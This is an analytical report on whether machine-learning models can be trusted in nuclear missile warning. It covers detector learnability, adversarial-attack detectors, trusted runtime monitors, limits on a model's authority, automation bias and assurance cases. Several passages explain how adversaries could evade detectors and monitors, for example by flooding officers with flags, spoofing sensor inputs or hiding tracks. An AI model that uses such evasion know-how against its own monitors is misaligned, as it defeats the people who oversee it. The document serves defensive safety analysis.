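An out-of-distribution detector has to recognize unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to do this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They considered pairs of sources, one producing familiar inputs and the other unfamiliar ones. They called the task *learnable* for a set of such pairs if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error on every pair as the training data grows.

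They proved that no algorithm can do this for all possible pairs. Where the two sources overlap, the best rule depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contains no information about that. An expanded version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), showed that removing the overlap isn't always enough. Even without overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The model described earlier, with five features and 100 levels for each, would meet that condition. But the guarantee applies as training data grows without limit, and the Space Force records only five or six real launches a month.

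Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed the amount of data needed to vary with each pair of sources, one producing familiar inputs and the other unfamiliar ones. Learning to detect the unfamiliar inputs was still impossible when they assumed only that the two sources don't overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many pairs. It became possible when a fixed minimum distance separated the sources. They suggest that detectors do well on standard tests partly because the test data has helpful properties of this kind.

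These theorems show that a detector's success depends on assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, not that every detector will fail in practice. An enemy has good reason to violate those assumptions. For example, it can choose a missile and flight path that resemble a satellite launch, which removes the difference the detector needs to tell one from the other.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Designers now test their detectors more often against attackers who know about them. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to judge the classifier's answer, then tested it with attacks aimed at both networks and with attacks it hadn't seen in training. When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary images, the second network caught between 21 and 29 percent of attacks that changed each pixel by up to 3 percent. They had trained it only against L-infinity changes. When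 it was set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary images, an L2 attack got past it about 95 percent of the time on two of three image collections and 38 percent of the time on the third. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, also uses attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together.

The best detection results come from tests against standard attacks. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power a small chip used while classifying each input. In 318,400 trials, their detector missed 40 adversarial examples and flagged no clean inputs. The adversarial examples came from three well-known algorithms designed to fool the classifier. An attacker who also tried to keep the chip's power use normal would be a harder test.

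High detection rates can also depend on the exact settings used. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, retested a face-recognition detector from 2018. The published detection rate for one attack was 97 percent, but they got 19 percent with the default settings. They could match the published figure by changing one number. In another experiment, a setting that caught every successful attack also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 altered images that the classifier still labeled correctly. Results varied with the operating system and software library as well.

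Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested groups of inputs instead of single ones. Their method compares a recent batch with a store of clean examples and limits how often it flags a clean batch. It detected batches of ten attacked images almost every time when the attack changed each pixel by up to about 1.6 percent. They also report that it withstood an adaptive attack, although nobody else appears to have confirmed this. If a warning center received 10,000 events a day, ten would arrive in about a minute and a half, which is fast enough to be useful. But a single deceptive track would make up only 10 percent of a batch of ten, and the smallest share of attacked inputs they tested was 20 percent.

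*Stateful* detectors instead look for someone sending many similar inputs to learn how a model responds. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded only by adding so much noise that it defeated its own purpose. A state attacking a warning system might not mind the noise, and it would probably practice on its own copy of the model, where the detector couldn't observe the inputs.

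### Thousands of false flags for each true one

Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false flags, because attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system processes 10,000 events a day and faces one deceptive input in ten years. Suppose also that its detector flags 0.1 percent of ordinary events and catches 99 percent of attacks. Over the decade, the detector would raise about 36,500 false flags from 36.5 million events and, most likely, one true flag.

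A small staff could check the ten flags a day. The greater danger is that officers would learn to dismiss flags after years of seeing that many false ones every day. For a flag to be as likely true as false, the false-flag rate would have to be about one in 37 million ordinary events. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 110 million ordinary events without a false flag, or 30 years of data.

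Even Paul and Zuzak's results fall far short of that. Their figures imply that roughly 68,000 of the trials used ordinary inputs. Although none of those inputs was falsely flagged, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.004 percent, or about 1,600 false flags in the decade. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, at its 1 percent setting, would raise 365,000 false flags and probably miss the attack.

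### What a flag should mean in a crisis

A flag is more likely to be correct when attacks are more likely. If officers in a crisis believe that one input in 100 is hostile, a flag from the 99 percent detector raises the probability that an input is hostile to 91 percent. But this assumes that the detector still flags only 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs. Exercises, missile movements and extra satellite launches could make ordinary data look unusual. If the detector flagged 10 percent of ordinary inputs, a flagged input would have only a 9 percent chance of being hostile.

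Officers would also need to know what to do with a flagged input. If they ignore it, an enemy can hide a real missile by getting the detector to flag it. If they trust the model's answer anyway, a deception that the detector caught can still cause a false alarm.

Sending every flagged input to a person avoids both mistakes, but it takes time. If five officers each need 30 seconds to compare a flagged track with the raw sensor data, they can check ten a minute. An enemy who triggers 200 flags can keep them busy for 20 minutes, the point at which the launch order goes out in Blair's timeline. Triggering flags is also easier than fooling the model, because the inputs only have to look strange.

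A good out-of-distribution detector should also flag a real first strike. Individual missiles might resemble past test launches, but the training data can't include a real nuclear attack with hundreds of missiles launched at once. If officers treated unfamiliar data as probably false, they would be most doubtful about the attack that the system exists to report. In 1983, Petrov was right to find a five-missile attack implausible, but an enemy could choose to begin with an attack that officers would find implausible.

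The most defensible rule is to disregard the model's answer when an input is flagged, without treating the flag as evidence for or against an attack. Officers would then rely on the raw infrared data, and on radar once it was available. Someone would still have to decide in advance what the system reports if time runs out before anyone has checked. An enemy could exploit a default of "no threat" to hide an attack, or a default of "threat" to cause a false alarm. Abstaining also leaves less time to decide, which matters most to a government that wants to keep the option of launch under attack.

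### Where detectors are useful

In peacetime, analysts could spend hours on each flagged event. They might discover a new type of missile, an unusual test or an early attempt at deception, and use the data to improve the model. A cautious enemy would try to avoid providing such examples, but some tests are hard to conceal.

Detectors are better suited to sensor faults than to attacks. A failing infrared sensor or a misaligned telescope can produce data far from anything normal, and nobody is adjusting the fault to escape detection. Zhou and colleagues warn that harmless changes in the data can also trigger their batch test. That sensitivity could help with maintenance, since a gradual change in ordinary readings may be the first sign of wear. Engineers could also create faults in spare equipment and measure how many the detector catches.

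## Whether a trusted monitor can contain an untrusted model

Aircraft engineers use *runtime assurance* to fly with components they can't fully verify. Unlike a detector, which examines a model's inputs, a simple, trusted monitor checks what the complex component is about to do and switches to a trusted fallback when needed. If this worked for missile warning, nobody would have to prove that the warning model resists attack, because the monitor would limit the damage when the model failed.

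### The simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the *simplex architecture*, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. A small trusted program then checks whether the list is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is. The design is worthwhile because checking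 that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

Flight controls need a different check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. The monitor only has to determine whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe afterward:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft.
3. If the fallback could recover from there, the switch lets the command through.
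4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the fallback while the aircraft is still in the safe region.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler second controller can handle. The second controller is based on the one Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

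The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. ASTM's runtime assurance standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses ground-collision avoidance as an example. In that example, the unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, Auto GCAS predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, starts a 5-G climb and then returns control. Preventing collisions is its third requirement, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

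The monitor must act while the jet is still high enough to pull up. Suppose a jet is descending at 100 meters per second and needs one second to roll upright. It can then slow its descent by 40 meters per second every second, roughly what a 5-G pull provides after subtracting gravity. The jet loses 100 meters during the roll and 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 meters during the pull-up, so the monitor must act at least 225 meters above the ground. If the height reading can be off by 50 meters, the monitor should act at 275 meters.

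In tests, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of about 0.18 percent on the failure rate under similar conditions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The count comes from one of the system's developers, but it is good evidence that a simple monitor can protect a component nobody can verify.

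### What the guarantee depends on

ASTM defines where such a guarantee applies. Let D_F be the set of situations in which at least one fallback can keep the system safe, and D_M the set in which the monitor can detect that something is going wrong. The guarantee covers only the situations in both sets:

D = D_F ∩ D_M

In the jet example, D_F contains heights above 225 meters, and D_M contains places where the terrain map is correct and the height reading is accurate to within 50 meters. ASTM requires designers to calculate this coverage and make sure the system operates only inside it.

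The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to find the safe region. Engineers can calculate it in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback maneuver during flight, as Auto GCAS does. Both ways require a safe region that engineers can measure, a fallback that is safe within it, and trustworthy sensor readings, all of which are hard to get in missile warning.

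A safe region is harder to define for a warning center than for a jet, whose height and speed show how close it is to hitting the ground. The danger at a warning center is a wrong report, and whether a report is wrong depends on whether an attack is under way, which is what the model is supposed to find out. The check in Sha's sorting example doesn't carry over well either, because an officer can check a reported launch by examining one track but would have to search all the data again to check a report of "no launch."

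No answer is a safe fallback. A false "attack" could lead a president to start a nuclear war, and a false "no attack" could leave leaders without warning of a real attack. "Medium confidence" isn't safe either, because in Blair's timeline it triggers the call to the president. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cites methods that keep a system safe despite errors in the monitor's estimate of its state. One approach is to choose an action that is safe in every situation consistent with the readings. During the first minutes of a warning, those situations may include both an attack and a harmless launch, and no answer is safe in both.

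A warning center could fall back on its older rule-based software, as the Boeing 777 can fall back on the 747's control laws. But this would be safe only if the older software gave the correct answer, and an enemy may have spent years studying how to deceive it.

Waiting for more evidence is the closest thing to a safe fallback, but a government can wait for long only if it gives up the option of launching under attack. It would then have to rely on its submarines surviving a first strike, and it would risk losing its land-based missiles and the leaders who could order a response.

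ASTM requires the fallback to use only data that a trusted component has checked, but an enemy may be able to produce false data that passes the checks. According to Wetsig's *AFMC team receives prestigious award for life-saving aircraft technology*, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database. If the height reading were 300 meters too high, the jet in the example would hit the ground before the reading fell to 275. If it were 300 meters too low, the monitor would take control unnecessarily at a true height of 575 meters.

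Fake GPS signals already deceive the terrain monitors on airliners, which warn the pilots but don't take control. In March 2024, they caused one to warn the captain of a Boeing 777 to "pull up" at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, far above any terrain, according to Tong and Churchill's *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (2024). *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some false alerts led pilots to climb rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain alerts also take priority over alerts about nearby aircraft, so a deceived monitor can create a new danger of collision.

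A warning center's monitor would have the same weakness if it read the infrared data that the enemy was manipulating. A monitor that used radar would be harder to deceive, but in Blair's timeline it would have no data for roughly the first ten minutes.

Timing is another problem. Auto GCAS can measure within seconds whether a jet is clear of the ground, but in Blair's timeline the launch order goes out before the first warheads land. If the attack isn't real, the proof may come only when the expected explosions don't happen, which is too late to withdraw the order. For much of the time available, there may be no situation in which the monitor can tell that the model is wrong and the fallback is known to be safe, so D, in ASTM's terms, would be close to empty.

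### Combining a model with older software

A warning center could instead run the model alongside its older software and combine their answers. Suppose each program misses 2 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless events, and their errors are independent. The table compares two ways to combine the answers, on ordinary data and when an enemy controls the model's answers.

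| Rule | Situation | Missed attacks | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either program can raise an alarm | No deception | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| Either program can raise an alarm | Enemy controls the model's answer | 2% | 100% |
| Both programs must agree | No deception | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Both programs must agree | Enemy controls the model's answer | 100% | 1% |

If either program can raise an alarm, an attack stays hidden only if both fail, but deceiving one is enough to cause a false alarm. The reverse is true if both must agree, as infrared and radar must under dual phenomenology. A government could choose the rule that guards against the error it fears more, but an enemy who knew the rule could try to cause the other error.

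No other fixed rule for combining two yes-or-no answers solves this. When the programs disagree, the system can raise an alarm or stay silent, as in the table, or it can follow the model or the older software. If it always follows one program, an enemy who deceives that program can cause either error. The system could instead report the disagreement to an officer, but that takes time, as reporting a detector's flags does.

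A third program would help if the enemy could deceive only one. Suppose two of the three must agree to raise an alarm, and the third has the same error rates as the others. An enemy who controls one program's answer can then make the system miss 3.96 percent of attacks and raise false alarms for 1.99 percent of harmless events. Both errors stay limited, but this depends on the other two programs failing independently of each other and of the deception.

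That is unlikely if all three read the same infrared data. A decoy that burns like a missile could fool all of them, and adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the simplex design to vehicle perception software, states that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. Engineers have a similar worry about digital controls in nuclear power plants. *GURU* (2026) cites research that identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main threat to redundancy, and the use of different designs as the established defense. For missile warning, the most useful difference would be a sensor that relies on other physics, such as radar, but radar brings back the ten-minute delay.

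### Checking tracks against physics

A monitor can rule out some false warnings, although it can't confirm that a warning is true. ASTM requires *dynamic consistency* checks, which compare independent measurements with a known model of how things behave. A warning center could check each track's speed, acceleration and path this way. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometers per second, so a track that appears to move at 20 kilometers per second is almost certainly an error.

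Such checks limit false alarms from corrupted data, failed equipment and careless tampering. A similar check on missile counts might have caught the error caused by a failed chip in June 1980. But the checks can't prevent a false alarm caused by a decoy rocket, because the decoy is a real rocket and obeys the laws of physics. They might also have passed the simulated attack data that caused the false alarm of November 1979.

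An enemy could also use the checks to hide a missile. Suppose the monitor rejects anything faster than 10 kilometers per second. A missile moving at 3 kilometers per second covers 30 kilometers between two position readings taken ten seconds apart. If the enemy uses a bright light to shift the second reading forward by 100 kilometers, the missile appears to have covered 130 kilometers at 13 kilometers per second, and the monitor rejects it. The monitor should therefore flag an implausible track for an officer instead of deleting it.

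### Restricting what the model may change

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says a simplex design is meant to limit a learned component's authority, not to make the component fully verifiable. In its proposed design, the component can act only while its safety conditions hold. A warning center can't check those conditions during an attack, but it can limit the model's authority permanently.

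One rule would let the model add tracks to the list that officers review but never remove any. Every track the older software finds would stay on the list, so an attack would be no more likely to be missing from it than with the older software alone. A short program could enforce the rule by comparing the list before and after the model runs, much as Sha's design restricts the sorting program. Engineers could formally verify the short program, and the guarantee would hold even if an enemy controlled the model completely.

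The rule doesn't help with attacks that both programs miss, and an enemy could make the model flood the list with false tracks. A cap on additions would limit the flood. If the model can add at most 20 tracks in any ten minutes, and officers check ten tracks a minute, as in the earlier example, the additions would take them at most two minutes to check. Officers could also check the older software's tracks first.

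But the rule loses much of the models' benefit. Northrop Grumman's software would cut false tracks by 80 percent, and a model that can't remove tracks can't reduce the officers' workload. Letting the model rank tracks without deleting any would recover some of the benefit but create a new way to hide a missile. At the same rate, officers would reach the last track on a list of 200 after about 20 minutes, by which time the launch order may already have gone out. The center would need a time limit for reviewing every track, whatever its rank, and enough officers to meet it.

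A second rule would let officers at NORAD and Strategic Command declare medium or high confidence only on evidence that didn't come from the model. An enemy who controlled the model could then fill the list with false missiles but couldn't trigger the call to the president through software alone. The center would also have to stop the model from lowering the official confidence level, because an enemy could otherwise use the model to delay the call until the radars detected the missiles.

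This rule slows the response to an attack that only the model detects, because officers must find other evidence before raising the confidence level. It also can't stop the model's score from influencing how an officer reads an unclear image.

With both rules in force, the official report depends on the older software and the officers, so an enemy who deceives the model can't directly hide an attack or cause a false report of one. The enemy can still deceive the older software, as it could before the center installed the model.

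Separate computers would help enforce these rules. The center could send the model a copy of the sensor data through a link that physically carries data only one way. A crash or hidden malicious code in the model's software then couldn't alter the original data or slow the older software. This would help meet two of Sha's requirements for a simplex system, that the complex component can't corrupt the trusted ones and that the trusted ones run on time.

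The model would still need a way to send suggestions to the officers. A small trusted program could restrict that channel to short messages in a fixed format, such as a position, a time and a score. But the separation begins only where the data splits, so a decoy in front of the satellite or an intruder in the equipment before that point would affect both copies.

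## Whether keeping the model advisory contains the danger

Engineers could build such restrictions into a warning center, but governments have mostly relied on the simpler rule that software may advise but a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An *advisory* model gives people alerts, rankings or scores but takes no action itself. The rule would stop a deceived model from launching missiles. But an enemy who wants to hide an attack, or provoke one, only has to mislead the people who read the model's output.

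### What governments have promised

The United States wrote its commitment into the defense act for fiscal 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress also said that careful use of machine learning could make early-warning networks more secure, as long as it didn't make critical nuclear systems easier to compromise. The advocacy group that helped draft the section interprets it as allowing AI in early warning, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

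In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a "valuable first step" and describes progress since then as modest. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, also presents the agreement as only a starting point.

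In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than Section 1638, which requires human action only in executing the decision, and the difference matters because missile warning informs the decision. But a government could claim to meet even the 2022 standard if an officer watched a screen from which software had already removed most of the tracks.

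The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems themselves, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against the resolution, which isn't legally binding. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

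In November 2026, Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that talks among Russia, the United States and China before a summit in Shenzhen might produce an agreement on controlling AI in nuclear arsenals. The leaders' statement eight days later, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), didn't mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Страх в Китай*, a Bulgarian summary of New York Times reporting, adds that Washington and Beijing have held no formal talks on human control since the 2024 agreement.

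Other governments have used similar language. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

None of these promises limits how software may filter, rank or score warning data. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared US-Chinese definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The phrase might mean that officers examine every track, or that a president approves a strike after reading a summary written by software.

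### How advice reaches the decision

The model has the most influence when it filters tracks, because nobody can question a track that isn't on the screen. If Northrop Grumman's software moved 80 percent of false tracks to a separate file where officers could still check them, the file would receive about 5,200 of the Space Force's 6,500 potential events a month. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 43 hours a month and might go years without finding a mistake. Most people would have stopped checking carefully long before an enemy hid a missile in the file.

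Ranking affects how officers interpret the tracks as well as how long each one waits. An enemy who could push a few obviously spurious tracks to the top of the list might persuade officers that a sensor was failing before they reached the tracks of real missiles.

The model's score can mislead officers because it looks like a probability. Even if 97 percent of past tracks that scored 0.97 were missiles, that rate doesn't show how likely a track is to be a missile when an enemy has designed it to score 0.97. A score that raises a warning team's confidence from "no" to "medium" can trigger the call to the president, even though the model has only given advice.

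Advice also affects how long people have to think. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is a rival's forecast, not a US plan, but it shows why faster processing doesn't necessarily give leaders more time. If a model classifies a launch in five seconds, a deception becomes easier to catch only if commanders let officers spend the remaining minutes on the raw data instead of moving the deadline forward.

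Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar shift across military work, in which people hand technical details and parts of their judgment to software so that they can concentrate on larger decisions. In missile warning, an enemy would hide the deception in those technical details.

### Whether people check the advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert without checking evidence they could easily consult. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. An enemy could exploit the first error to cause a false alarm and the second to hide an attack.

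*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. The participants, a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI.

In one experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly biased against its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those with the most knowledge. If warning officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the experimenters measured people's knowledge instead of assigning it at random, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants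 could explain part of the pattern.

The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent. A label such as "certified" or "verified" could therefore change how officers treat a model's advice without changing the model. This gives some support to Cullen and colleagues' concern that people will treat certified models as secure.

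The participants were members of the public, and nothing serious depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more skeptical, or they might defer more because they have only minutes to decide. Experiments with serving military personnel are harder to find, and none appear to have been published on missile-warning crews.

The best-known evidence from combat comes from the US Army's Patriot air-defense system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, killing both airmen. British investigators concluded that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was also still in transit, so the crew had little to check the software against. On April 2 Patriot missiles killed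 the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook his jet for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It added that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error could kill friendly crews. In missile warning, too, harmless events far outnumber real attacks. Nobody was trying to deceive the Patriots, so these cases show how crews responded to accidental errors. An enemy could cause such errors deliberately and time them for when the crew's other sources of information were down.

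*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air-defense incidents and accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. According to *Страх в Китай*, some Chinese researchers also worry that commanders would trust automated assessments too much in a crisis.

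Agahi's more recent example is a strike on February 28, 2026 that killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during a war in which the US military used AI to help identify targets. She treats it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike is weaker evidence of automation bias than the Patriot cases, because faulty intelligence can cause such a strike even if nobody defers to software.

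### What an alarm is worth when someone may have faked it

Even officers with no automation bias would have trouble deciding how much weight to give the model. Suppose they start with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a particular event is a real attack. The model detects 99 percent of attacks, and in tests it raised a false alarm for 0.099 percent of other events. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds by the chance of an alarm during an attack (d), divided by the chance of an alarm otherwise (f):

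odds after an alarm = (1/10,000) × d/f = (1/10,000) × 0.99/0.00099 = 1/10

The alarm makes the odds a thousand times higher, although a real attack is still unlikely. Now suppose that in a further 1 percent of the events that aren't attacks, someone successfully deceives the model into raising an alarm. If s is this share, the chance of a false alarm becomes f + s:

odds after an alarm = (1/10,000) × 0.99/(0.00099 + 0.01) ≈ 1/111

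The alarm now multiplies the odds by about 90 instead of 1,000, even though none of the model's test results has changed.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of s. The last column shows the results if the model never raised a false alarm on ordinary data.

| Non-attack events that are successful deceptions | Odds of a real attack after an alarm | Odds with no ordinary false alarms |
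| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 10 | Certain |
| 0.01% | 1 to 11 | About even |
| 0.1% | 1 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| 1% | 1 to 111 | 1 to 101 |
| 10% | 1 to 1,020 | 1 to 1,010 |

An alarm can't multiply the odds by more than 1/s, however well the model does in tests. If s is 1 percent, the limit is 100, and eliminating every ordinary false alarm would improve the odds only from 1:111 to 1:101.

No test measures s, because it depends on who wants to cause a false alarm, whether they try and whether they succeed. It also can't stay at 1 percent in peacetime, because at 6,500 events a month that would mean 65 successful deceptions, and officers would soon notice. A value of 1 percent makes sense only for a particular moment, such as a crisis in which a third party wants two rivals to fight.

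In a crisis, officers might start with odds of 100 to 1 against a real attack. If they ignore deception, an alarm shifts the odds to 10 to 1 in favor. If they assume a 10 percent chance that an adversary would trigger a false alarm when there is no attack, the odds after the same alarm are about 10 to 1 against.

The model's silence loses value in the same way. Suppose officers initially put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10. If the model misses only 1 percent of attacks, its silence lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,000. If an enemy can hide half of all attacks from the model, its silence lowers them only to about 1 to 20.

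### The case for taking advice

People make mistakes too, and officers already depend on software because they can't study all the raw infrared data. The realistic alternative to a warning model is older software and tired people. Agahi notes that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Recognizing faulty sensors could prevent some false alarms even if the model gave no protection against an enemy's attack.

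Better information might also calm a crisis. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that officials at Rhombus Power, which sells AI for strategic decisions, credit the company's own software with reducing tensions between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases wasn't preparation for nuclear escalation. The article also reports that about 78 percent of the software's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate. An overall rate like this gives little indication of how the software would do on a rare event such as a nuclear attack.

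Supporters can also argue that commanders can reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures. Officers could practice with advice that is sometimes wrong. A display could show the sensor data beside the score, or replace the score with the features that produced it.

How much this helps depends on how often the enemy succeeds. Suppose officers working without a model miss 5 percent of attacks. With honest advice they miss 1 percent, but when an enemy has deceived the model, they follow it and miss 40 percent. If q is the chance that the enemy deceives the model, they miss this share of attacks:

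(1 − q) × 1% + q × 40%

This equals 5 percent when q is about 10 percent. If the enemy succeeds more often than that, the officers would do better without the model. If training and display design reduce the 40 percent to 15 percent, the model remains worthwhile until q reaches about 29 percent. Better training can therefore make up for some weakness in the model, but the owner still has to judge whether q is below the limit.

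### When a human check is independent

An officer's confirmation is useful evidence only if the officer would often withhold it when the model is wrong. Suppose an officer who examines the raw data confirms 95 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false alarms. For the alarm that left the odds of a real attack at 1 to 111, confirmation would multiply the odds by 19, to about 1 to 6. If seeing the model's score first leads the officer to confirm 90 percent of false alarms, confirmation would only raise the odds to 1 to 105, though the government could still truthfully claim that a human had checked the warning.

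The officer also needs evidence that the deception hasn't affected. Raw infrared data can show that an intruder altered a track inside the ground network, but neither that data nor radar would show that a rocket is a decoy.

Suppose a radar check is as accurate as the model was in its tests, so that confirmation multiplies the odds by 1,000. If the deceptions affect only the infrared data, radar confirmation raises the odds of an attack from 1:111 to about 9:1. If the deceptions are all decoy rockets that also fool the radar, confirmation raises the odds only to about 1:102.

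Officers have time for only some of these checks. At the earlier rate of ten tracks a minute, five officers could examine about 30 tracks in the three minutes that Blair's timeline gives between the first satellite detection and the confidence report. They could check a small reported attack, or a sample of a large one, but could not search thousands of rejected tracks for a hidden missile. Radar data arrives so late that the president would have only two to seven minutes to consider it.

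A warning center could protect the officers' judgment by having them record an assessment of the raw data before they see the model's score. It could also keep one team that never sees the model's output. Both measures use time or staff that the model was supposed to save. For its independence to affect the decision, that team would need the authority to stop a medium-confidence report, or at least to have its disagreement included in the briefing to the president.

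Commanders could measure how independent their officers are by giving them wrong advice in drills, on equipment separate from the working system. If officers rejected the advice in all 60 independent drills, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5 percent on how often they accept wrong advice under similar conditions. The drills would have to include convincing deceptions, since officers who reject an obvious error may still accept a subtle one.

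## How an assurance case for a warning model would be built and where it breaks

Tests, proofs, trusted monitors and officers' checks each deal with part of the risk that an enemy will deceive a warning model. Engineers combine such evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Writing one for a warning model would show officials which steps of the argument have good evidence and which have none.

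### The parts of a case

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the basic parts of an assurance case. A *claim* states a property of something, such as "the train is safe". *Evidence* is a test result, proof or other record that bears directly on a claim. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim above it. Arguments often depend on *assumptions*, which the writers of the case take as true. A *defeater* is a doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step of the case.

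Suppose engineers claim that a model can't remove a track from the officers' list. Their evidence is a proof that a short program restores any missing track. They assume that the warning center's computer runs the program they verified. One defeater is that an intruder could replace the program after it was verified. The engineers could address this by making the computer check the program's digital signature before each run.

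Engineers usually draw the case as a tree. In *Goal Structuring Notation*, a common standard, claims go in rectangles, steps of reasoning in parallelograms, evidence in circles and assumptions in ovals. Arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it. A claim with nothing below it is easy to spot, but an arrow looks the same whether the reasoning behind it is strong or weak.

### What existing methods offer against an enemy

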